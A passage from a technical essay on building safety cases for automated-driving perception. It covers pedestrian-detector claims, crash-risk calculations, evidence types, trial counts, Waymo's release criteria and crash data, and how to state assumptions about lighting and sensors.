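The second result is odd. The two were closing at about 19 metres per second, so the car had roughly one second to brake. At the deceleration of 7 metres per second squared from the earlier example, it should have lost about 7 metres per second, but it lost 0.01. The paper says that SMIRK braked but barely slowed the car, but doesn't explain why. Both tests count as passes because the claim requires only that SMIRK start braking. If it had included a maximum impact speed, at least one test would probably have failed.

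Some detector errors are harmless. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian's body but leaves out an outstretched arm, the overlap with the correct box may be less than half. The test then counts a false positive, even though the car would be right to brake. Missing a pedestrian in one image matters little if the detector finds them a tenth of a second later, but 20 misses in a row could be fatal. Two detectors with the same miss rate can therefore pose very different risks.

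SMIRK's safety case does not include a calculation of how much risk its thresholds allow. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and based other limits on earlier research, although they checked that the 93% worked for SMIRK. The GSN diagram links the recognition component to the rest of the car through an assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. RISE also assumes that the organisation around SMIRK fulfils all of ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software failures.

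### Deriving a detector's requirements from crash risk

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, replace the assumption that the detector's requirements are correct with an argument. They start from the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divide it among specific hazards:

P(crash) ≤ R + the sum, over all listed hazards, of E × M × C

E is how often a dangerous situation arises, such as approaching a stopped car. M is the probability that the detector then makes a dangerous series of errors, and C is the probability that those errors lead to a crash. R covers hazards that nobody listed. For each hazard, the developer must also show that no other series of errors could cause the crash, since otherwise M would be too low.

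Salay and colleagues give the example of a car with a top speed of 40 km/h that uses LIDAR to detect other vehicles. As it approaches a stopped car, the detector stops registering the obstacle and the car stops braking. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames at the detector's rate of ten frames a second, is enough to cause a collision. However, the car also has a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next and drops a vehicle only after nine misses in a row. For a collision to occur, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames.

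Next, they tested the detector on recordings from a German city. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If each miss is independent of the others and has probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

M = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

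where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives about 0.00001 for ordinary scenes and 0.002 for crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the result is about 0.0001 per approach.

For the remaining factors, Salay and colleagues made cautious choices. They assumed an intersection every 500 metres, a stopped car at each one, and a crash whenever the detector missed the car 14 times. The resulting upper limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. For a car that produces ten frames a second at 40 km/h, that is one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, or 125 hours of driving. The true rate could be far lower, but this limit is too high to support an argument that a fleet is safe. It also covers only one hazard, because the example leaves R open.

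Because the calculation is explicit, a developer can see what to improve. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the limit, even though the detector's observed miss rate was slightly lower there, mainly because a sample of only 67 frames has a large margin of error. Testing more crowded scenes might therefore reduce the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

The calculation also produces a better component claim than a general accuracy score, which counts every error, including a missed bicycle on the far side of the road. This claim counts only frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead, and the argument links its threshold to a crash rate.

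### What the linking argument assumes about the rest of the car

Salay and colleagues explicitly assume that every other component works as designed. The figure of 14 misses depends on the tracker, the brakes and the frame rate, none of which is part of the detector. If a software update made the tracker drop a vehicle after three misses instead of nine, eight misses would be enough, and the probability of a dangerous series in an ordinary scene would rise from about 1 in 87,000 to about 3 in 100, even though the detector and its test results had not changed. A row for this detector should therefore list the tracker's setting among its assumptions. Developers can also put a known failure rate, such as a sensor's, into the calculation instead of assuming that the part never fails.

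The assumption that misses are independent is more doubtful. Salay and colleagues point out that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses a strange shape in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If only one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, the probability of a dangerous series of misses would be at least 0.001, ten times the calculated limit. SMIRK creates such a series by design, because once its anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images. A construction worker rejected at 40 metres would still be ignored as the car approached.

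R is also hard to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles in the United States, and using the remaining 0.6% as a basis for R. But that list describes crashes by human drivers, and an ADS may crash in ways that people don't.

### Driving models with no detector to test

Most of this work relies on a detector whose output a tester can compare with the truth. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) keeps that design, using a braking system much like SMIRK, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. Other researchers have extended SMIRK's images from one pedestrian to several. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) applies AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error. The vehicle has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time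 as possible in unsafe zones, so the requirements concern its behaviour rather than boxes around pedestrians.

Component claims are harder to write for a model that turns camera images directly into driving actions. If the car fails to brake, the model may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected them and output the wrong action. Without a separate detector, there is no output against which to test a claim such as "misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". Testers can still measure whether the car stops, but each encounter gives them only one result, whereas SMIRK's camera gave them ten images a second.

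SimLingo is a model of this kind. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and written instructions and produces both driving actions and text. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for it. The case starts with five functions: SimLingo processes camera information properly, reaches its destination, comments on the driving situation, aligns its actions and rejects dangerous instructions. If a safety case used the comments in place of a detector's output, a claim about the text would need a second claim that the car does what the text describes, because a model could write "slowing for a pedestrian" without slowing down.

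Yu and colleagues concentrate on how the model responds to instructions rather than on detailed claims about perception. They provide two GSN templates, one for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The developer divides each argument by driving situation, with nine for SimLingo, including waiting at an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The right response depends on the situation as well as the words, since an instruction to reverse may be safe on an empty road but deadly with a child behind the car.

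Both templates are necessary, as are both directions of SMIRK's "if and only if". A model that refused every instruction would satisfy the argument about dangerous instructions, but the vehicle would never go anywhere. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction.

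The claims in the paper are not yet testable in the way that SMIRK's are. "Processes information properly" has the same flaw as "detects pedestrians reliably", and the discussion of rejecting dangerous instructions sets no threshold. The safety case does state that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, which supplies part of the conditions. A developer could turn one branch into a leaf claim as follows, with invented numbers and an invented version:

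| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The whole driving model |
| Property | Share of runs in which the car stays still after an instruction to reverse |
| Threshold | At least 99.9% |
| Conditions | CARLA; daylight; a pedestrian 1–5 m behind the car and visible to its camera; 50 wordings of the instruction |
| Version | Release 2.1 |

Writing out the conditions also reveals a problem with reversing, because a forward-facing camera cannot see a pedestrian behind the car. The model would have to refuse every instruction to reverse, or the car would need another sensor. Yu and colleagues plan to add templates for ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, which would make it much harder to list every wording in such a claim.

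## Choosing the type of evidence for each claim

A developer could test a claim such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres" on recorded images, in a simulator, on a track or on public roads, and each result would depend on different assumptions. The type of evidence chosen therefore determines much of what belongs in the assumptions column.

### Evidence that needs no driving

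Design analysis works out what follows from drawings, specifications and physics. The stopping distance of 14.4 metres in the 40 km/h example comes from a small design analysis. Engineers can do this kind of analysis before the car exists, for example to find blind spots from the planned positions of the sensors. It can show that a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop in time, but somebody still has to measure whether the real brakes achieve that. Design analysis assumes that the finished car matches the design.

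A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of the software has some property for every possible input. Testing alone can rarely establish that, because there are too many inputs to try. The proof assumes that the model matches both the software and the world around it. For example, a proof might show that the braking manager always signals when the reported distance is too short. If the LIDAR reports distances half a second late, the proof is still valid, but the car may crash.

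Proofs about neural networks tend to be narrower. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates at Adelard for a British defence laboratory, describe formal verification of a network's robustness as one possible source of evidence. Such a proof can show that slight noise in an image does not change the network's output, but not that the output is correct, so a network that consistently misclassified a pedestrian as a lamp post could pass.

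In a process audit, an auditor checks whether a team followed a procedure. An audit could support the claim that nobody trained the detector on the test images, which matters because a detector usually does better on images it has already seen. But a team can follow every procedure and still build a poor detector. The auditor also assumes that the records describe what people actually did.

A bench test measures how one part performs outside the car, such as how quickly a brake actuator responds. Anyone who uses the result as evidence about the car assumes that the part works equally well there, where heat, vibration or low voltage may slow it down.

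A software test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example for YOLOv3, an earlier relative of SMIRK's pedestrian detector. The network processes at least 20 images a second from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. This result supports a claim about speed, because speed usually doesn't depend on the training data. It is unlikely to support a claim about accuracy on the road, because the photographs probably don't resemble what the car's camera will record.

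Their example claim about accuracy is that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them, assuming that the lights in the test images are representative. The evidence is a test on images of traffic lights, in which the network finds at least 87% of the lights. The claim doesn't quite match this result, which is a percentage of lights, not images. If the network finds three of the four lights at a junction, it has found 75% of them, but it's unclear from the claim whether that image counts as a success.

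### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator lets a team repeat a near-collision thousands of times without endangering anyone, and Borg and colleagues ran all their SMIRK tests in one. Relying on simulator results means assuming that nothing the simulator omits or gets wrong would change them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, compared simulator and laboratory tests of a golf cart that controlled its own speed using cameras, a LIDAR and a version of YOLO. Everything in the simulator was virtual, while in the laboratory the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels that showed people or cars.

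The laboratory tests revealed three problems that never appeared in the simulator:

- YOLO often classified the panel with a car on it as a bed, probably because of the blank white space around the picture.
- After a single braking signal, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. One false reading was therefore enough to bring it to a halt.
- The LIDAR was supposed to cover the cameras' blind spot, but it sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there.

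The bed is arguably a fault in the test, since cars on the road don't have white borders. The other two problems could matter in traffic. The small laboratory also made the test less realistic. The team scaled down the distances to fit the room, and the cart's distance readings varied widely because its vision sensors were less accurate at close range.

The simulator's LIDAR model was so slow that the team used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the delay accumulated. The timing changed from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable, and repeatability is one of the main reasons for using a simulator. If a new software version brakes earlier than the old one, the cause could be either the new code or the simulator's timing.

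A developer can check a simulator by repeating some of its tests on a track and comparing the results. If the detection distances agree in dry daylight, that supports using the simulator for those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate in fog. The simulator therefore needs its own row in the evidence table, with a claim about how closely it matches the track and under which conditions.

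### Tracks, test drives and vehicles in service

A closed-track test uses a real car on real asphalt without putting anyone outside the test at risk. It can support a claim that the car brakes for a dummy under the conditions the testers arranged, but it does not show how often those conditions arise in traffic.

Test drives on public roads expose the car to situations that nobody planned. These drives are hard to repeat, and the supervising driver may prevent a crash that would have revealed a fault. Engineers then have to estimate, usually by simulation, what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

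Field data, collected from vehicles in service, are the only direct measurement of how often the complete system crashes in normal use. However, they become available only after the public has faced the risk, and they describe the software that was running at the time.

| Evidence type | Claim it can support | What it leaves open | Assumption it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | The car stops in 14.4 m if it brakes at 7 m/s² | Whether it brakes at 7 m/s² | The car matches the design |
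| Bench test | The brake actuator responds within 0.1 s | Whether the car stops in time | The part works the same way in the car |
| Software test | The detector finds 93% of pedestrians in a set of images | Whether it does so on the road | The images resemble what the camera will record |
| Simulation | The car brakes in 1,000 variations of an encounter | Whether real sensors and tyres behave this way | The simulator reproduces everything that affects the result |
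| Closed track | The car detects a dummy from 15 m | How often pedestrians step out | The track and dummy resemble roads and people |
| Public road test | The car copes with ordinary traffic on the test routes | Whether severe crashes are rare enough | The routes resemble the service area; the supervisor does not hide failures |
| Field data | The fleet's crash rate so far | Whether the next release is as safe | Records are complete; future software and roads resemble past ones |
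| Formal proof | The software always signals when the reported distance is too short | Whether the reported distance is right | The model matches the software and the world |
| Process audit | Nobody trained the detector on the test images | Whether the detector works | The records are accurate |

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

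(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by the exact formula). Running 10,000 clean trials is not enough, because a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 3,300 would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

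The bound rises with every failure. With one failure it is about 4.7/n, so the team needs roughly 47,000 trials, and with two it needs 63,000. After fixing the fault, the team needs new trials. Rerunning the same ones doesn't bring the number back down to 30,000, because the team has adapted the software to those cases.

It is easy to overestimate how many test images are independent. At SMIRK's minimum rate of ten images a second, a camera records 30,000 images in 50 minutes. Suppose these come from 1,000 encounters with 30 images each, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image also misses that person in the other 29. The team then has only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times too high for the claim.

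The trials also have to be representative. Thirty thousand encounters at noon without a failure bound the failure rate only for noon. Testers often include a larger share of difficult situations than the car would normally meet. This helps them find faults, but it makes the raw failure rate differ from the rate on the road. They can correct for this by weighting each situation by its frequency in traffic, as Salay and colleagues did with crowded and ordinary scenes, but the result then also depends on the assumed frequencies.

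### Why rare crashes require so many miles

Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The golf-cart report by Bloomfield and colleagues uses a human rate of 2 to 3 deaths per billion miles, which would raise the requirement to 1 to 1.5 billion miles.

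RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated that demonstrating the safety of autonomous vehicles by driving them would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles.

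Fleets have grown much larger since then. The robotaxi company Waymo reports on its safety data page that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about a year and a half. However, Waymo's vehicles drove these miles after release, while Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release.

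The mileage is already enough to support some claims. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. That puts the 95% upper bound on the crash rate at about 0.029 per million miles, one seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human average.

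Waymo drove these miles with many versions of its software. "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," Phil Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026). If none of the earlier miles counted, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has such crashes no more often than human drivers. The whole fleet drives that far in just under four weeks. A developer who wants to count the earlier miles needs a row in the evidence table that lists what changed and explains why the old record still applies.

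### Starting from development evidence

Few claims depend on only one type of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that an assessor should base their initial confidence on evidence from development, such as tests, proofs and audits, and then raise or lower it based on trials. But each type uses different measures, which are hard to compare and combine.

One cautious way to do the calculation is conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply to automated vehicles. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method finds the most sceptical conclusion consistent with them:

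confidence = a × G / (a × G + (1 − a) × B)

Here a is the assessor's initial confidence that the software meets a demanding reliability target. G is the lowest probability that software meeting the target would produce the observed results, and B is the highest probability that unacceptably unreliable software would produce them.

Suppose, for the same claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, that the target is so demanding that software meeting it would almost certainly complete the trials without a failure. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence that the software meets the target needs about 29,400 clean trials to reach 95% confidence in the claim, nearly as many as the rule of three requires. An assessor who starts with 90% needs only about 7,500, so good development evidence can replace about 22,000 trials. But if the evidence doesn't support the 90%, dropping those trials is unjustified,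 so the table should list the initial confidence as an assumption, together with the evidence for it.

### Waymo's safety case and its twelve criteria

Waymo combines its evidence mostly by judgement. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company builds its safety case, which uses tables to set out claims in ordinary language. The paper divides hazards into three groups: architectural, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position; behavioural, such as driving too close to other road users; and operational, such as an intruder getting into the car.

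Waymo assesses how rigorous each method of producing evidence is (confidence) and whether it examined everything relevant (coverage). For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests examine how the car responds when someone else causes a conflict and all the car's systems are working. Even if the car does well, these tests can't support a claim about conflicts that the car itself causes or about driving with a broken sensor, so other methods have to cover those.

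Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit weaknesses, and with what consequences |
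| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver when others cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crash rates at each severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
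| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause severe injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff have dealt with every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks on the road and staff act on them |

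Some criteria concern performance and others process. The owner of each method reports to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result.

Predicted collision risk is the clearest link between evidence from before and after release. Waymo estimates a new release's crashes per million miles by combining real collisions and near-collisions, from testing and earlier service, with simulations of what would have happened in other circumstances. Reviewers compare the estimate with human crash rates and with previous releases. After approval, Waymo introduces the software gradually, with a cap on mileage and extra monitoring, and staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. Waymo can block a release, or restrict one already on the road, because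 of a single event, and Favarò and colleagues report that it has done both.

At first, such a check can detect only large errors. Suppose Waymo predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the first phase covered 2 million miles (both numbers are invented). The expected number of crashes would be 1.4, but even if the prediction were correct, there would be about a 5% chance of four or more. More frequent events, such as improper stops, would reveal a bad prediction sooner, although they are less directly related to injuries.

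The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, and no criterion has formal priority over the others, so an outsider can't tell which results would have stopped a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that regulators and the industry first have to agree on which measures to use, and they don't consider the twelve criteria sufficient on their own.

### Evidence that the developer publishes about itself

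Waymo designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that people may suspect a safety case of including only favourable information, and they hope publishing their approach will reduce this concern. Waymo also has a separate team write the safety case and another reviewer check it for bias, but they all work inside the company.

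Critics raise similar objections to the crash statistics. Quartz (2026) reports complaints that much of the data comes from the developer, that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, and that there have been too few severe crashes to draw firm conclusions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that companies report their data differently, so there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

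In reply, Waymo points out that its methods have passed peer review, that its crash counts come from federally required reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can therefore test its assumptions. For example, Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the correction.

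The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, addressed the same problem by adjusting the robotaxi data instead of the human data. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, excluded robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The two corrections led to almost the same result for injuries. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

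The IIHS study is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. No other company published its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. A row based on fleet data should therefore list who counted the crashes and who counted the miles.

Waymo uses its safety case, not the crash record, to argue that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check the predictions. Outsiders can examine the crash record in detail, but neither paper contains the safety case.

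### When the records omit the type of failure

Even complete crash and mileage counts can lack details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor, a program that checks each plan the driving software makes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening against a safe plan (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative). A detailed log records which failure happened, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

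The study is mathematical and uses no data from a real fleet. It compares four imaginary assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference. Two know the type of each failure and two do not. In each pair, one assumes only that the total failure probability can't be below some tiny minimum, and the other assumes a separate minimum for each type. All four start with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions.

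If there are no failures, all four assessors need the same number of clean decisions to reach 95% confidence in a less demanding limit, regardless of the level of detail. But suppose one failure occurs after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows the failure's type and assumes a minimum for each type needs roughly 10 trillion more clean decisions to return to 95% confidence. The two who don't know the type need about a thousandth as many. The fourth, who knows the type but assumes a minimum only for the total, can never return to 95%.

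If the failure was a false negative, a sceptic who knows this can argue that it is strong evidence against the monitor, because a good monitor might sometimes intervene unnecessarily but would almost never allow a dangerous plan. A sceptic who knows only that "something failed" can't make that argument, and so ends up more confident in the monitor despite having less information. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the most sceptical conclusion only for the data and model that the assessor uses, and here the coarse log doesn't record that the failure was a false negative.

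Salako and Muhammad offer a remedy for assessors whose log counts a monitor's failures but doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. If the log contains two failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each, then reports the lowest result. This can be very pessimistic, but it prevents the missing detail from making the monitor look better.

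An assessor may doubt that the car's decisions are independent. In one example, this doubt makes confidence first rise as clean decisions accumulate and then fall towards zero. A very long clean run becomes suspicious because the car may have spent the whole time in easy conditions. More miles on the same quiet roads would not resolve that doubt.

The thousandfold gap depends on extreme starting values, including a minimum of 1 in 10¹⁵ for each type of failure. Salako and Muhammad chose their reliability targets for illustration and don't convert failures per decision into crashes per mile. The direction of the error is more useful to a developer than its size, because it shows that a log should record the type of every failure, along with the software version and driving conditions.

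Recording the type can be difficult. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention, so engineers have to reconstruct it from the log, often in a simulator. A row based on field data may then need the same assumption about realism as a row based on simulation. Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in this labelling. Their results also apply only between major software updates, unless the assessor extends the model to cover the change.

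## Stating assumptions about light and blocked sensors

In their hand-drawn safety case for DeepNNCar, the small remote-control car, Ramakrishna and colleagues assume that the lighting is sufficient for the sensors to work. A light meter can't show this to be false, because the assumption defines sufficient light only by whether the sensors work. An assumption has to be as testable as a claim, so that someone can check it with an instrument. But the developer first has to notice the assumption, which is difficult after testing on a bright track with clean lenses.

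### Finding the assumptions behind a result

In the track test, a car at 40 km/h detected a pedestrian dummy from 15 metres away. A developer can start to identify what this result depends on by tracing the detector's input back to its source. The detector receives an image from the camera's chip, which receives light through a lens and a protective window. That light came from the sun or a lamp and bounced off the dummy. Each step adds a condition: the lamp is on, the clothes reflect enough light, nothing stands in the way, the window is clean and the image is recent. DeepNNCar's obstacle-detection row covers only the last step, the arrival of a camera frame. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, can help identify conditions for the middle steps. It distinguishes mud and insects on the window, which leave blind spots or weaken the signal,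 from strong sunlight, which saturates the sensor so that it misses targets.

The next step is to compare the test conditions with the ODD. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* shows how much a test can leave out. It applies to most new cars in the US from September 2029. These cars have drivers, but an ADS developer could easily reuse the test.

| Condition | In the official tests | Left out |
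|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | Dusk and dawn |
| Darkness | At most 0.2 lux, plus the car's headlamps | Lit streets |
| Low sun | Never less than 15° high and within 25° of the car's line of travel | Driving into a sunset |
| Weather | No rain, fog or smoke | Most of a wet winter |
| Sensors | Free of debris | Mud, insects, road salt |

A street crossing lit to 20 lux is a hundred times brighter than the limit for the dark test and a hundred times darker than the limit for the daylight test, so a car could pass both tests without anyone having tested it at that light level.

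Simulations can have similar gaps. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulation with the sun 10° below the horizon and 23° and 57° above it, but never just above the road ahead. The experiment also changes one condition at a time, so it couldn't reveal a detector that works in awkward sunlight and with a half-hidden object, but fails when the two occur together.

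A third method is to suppose that the test report is correct but one of the cars has hit a pedestrian anyway, and ask what happened. People outside the test team often give the best answers. A mechanic might suggest a replacement windscreen that distorts the camera's image. A paramedic might think of someone standing beside an ambulance with its lights flashing, and a road worker might mention reflective clothing.

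Hazard analysis makes this search more systematic. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, compare the real state of the world with the state the system believes it is in, for each action the system might take. Applied to the pedestrian, and with possible causes added, the comparison looks like this:

| Pedestrian in the road | Car's belief | Car's action | Outcome | Possible causes |
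|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Safe if there is room to stop | – |
| Yes | No | Continues | Collision | Darkness, glare, mud, a parked van |
| No | Yes | Brakes | Possible rear-end collision | Reflections, glare |
| No | No | Continues | Safe | – |

Glare can make sensors report obstacles that aren't there, as well as hide real ones. The third row is easy to forget because people tend to think only of the hidden ones. In *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), glare produced false obstacles in a robot's depth sensing. With standard processing, severe glare raised emergency stops from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 metres and cut the share of successful trips from 100% to 28.6%. A method that gave less weight to unreliable depth readings brought the success rate back up to 91.4%.

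These methods can produce an endless list, so the developer must decide how much detail is enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose model of its surroundings includes "walls". If the robot uses LIDAR, the model must also include what the walls are made of, because LIDAR may not detect a translucent one. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse. A reasonable rule is to split a condition in two only if the system might behave differently in each half.

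### Six fields for each entry

Once the developer has found an assumption, the entry needs enough information for someone else to check it. The dry road in the 40 km/h example shows what each field contains:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Deceleration the tyres can achieve |
| Unit | Metres per second squared, on the road where the car is driving |
| Range | 7 or more |
| Who guarantees it | Fleet operator for the tyres; nobody for the road surface |
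| How to check it | Rain sensor; wheel slip during ordinary braking |
| Response if it fails | Slow to 32 km/h |

According to the stopping-distance formula, a car travelling at 32 km/h on a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared needs 14.3 metres to stop, less than the 15 metres at which the camera detects the pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues use a similar example, a safe following distance calculated from assumed braking and road friction, and require the developer to validate and document those assumptions.

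The guarantor of an assumption is often outside the company. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, points out that no organisation is responsible for checking that all the parts of road transport work together. Each organisation makes assumptions about the others, and it isn't known how many of these are checked. MISRA would like organisations to publish their important assumptions but considers this unlikely, because they compete and guard their intellectual property. For example, a council that dims its street lamps after midnight has no particular reason to tell a robotaxi company. If nobody guarantees an assumption, the developer should write "nobody" in the table, because the car then has to cope by itself when the assumption fails.

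The check has to be fast enough for the response to help. At 40 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 1.35 seconds, so a check for splashed mud has to run several times a second. A yearly survey may be enough for the placement of street lamps.

### What "above 100 lumens" should have been

DeepNNCar's camera row has a number for light, but in the wrong unit. Lumens measure the total light that a lamp gives off, while lux measure the light that reaches a surface. One lux is one lumen per square metre. If a bare bulb shines equally in all directions, then

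lux = lumens / (4π × distance²)

A 100-lumen bulb therefore gives about 8 lux at 1 metre and 2 lux at 2 metres. One slightly brighter bulb at the far end of a dark hall would satisfy the row.

Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the camera worked best at 800 to 1,000 "lumens", but they may have meant lux. That many lumens is roughly the output of one household bulb, while 800 to 1,000 lux is the light level in a brightly lit workshop, which seems likelier for an indoor race track. Someone would have to repeat the measurement with a light meter to be sure.

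The unit also needs a measuring point, because overhead lamps light the floor better than the back of the leading car, which the follower's camera has to see. The range should be the tested 800 to 1,000 until someone tests a wider one. If the range applies at every point on the track, no separate uniformity requirement is needed, because the darkest point then has at least 80% as much light as the brightest.

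Glare needs its own entry, since a minimum light level can't exclude it and a lamp reflected in the shiny floor barely changes the average. A better measure is the share of pixels at maximum brightness. Flashing lights need one too, because an average over several seconds hides them. In the rewritten entries, the 1% limit and the details of the checks are invented:

| Quantity | Unit and measuring point | Range | Who guarantees it | Check | Response |
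|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light level | Lux on the back of the leader, anywhere on the track | 800–1,000 | Person who sets up the lamps | Light meter at ten points before each session | Adjust the lamps before driving |
| Glare | Share of image pixels at maximum brightness | At most 1% | Same person, who also covers shiny flooring | Software counts the pixels in every image | Stop the car |
| Flashing | Visible changes in brightness per second | None | Same person | Software compares successive images | Stop the car |

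### More light does not always help

A lighting guideline can supply a figure for a road car, but that figure may have been chosen for human drivers. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux at crossings, measured 1.5 metres above the road, so that drivers can see pedestrians. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether this lighting also helps cars that brake by themselves. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crossing, with street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. The strips help people recognise a moving human body.

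The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in only 2% of its trials, but the Honda hit it in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The Mazda's average speed reductions, with low-beam headlamps, show why a lux figure isn't enough:

| Dummy's clothing | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket over black | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
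| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

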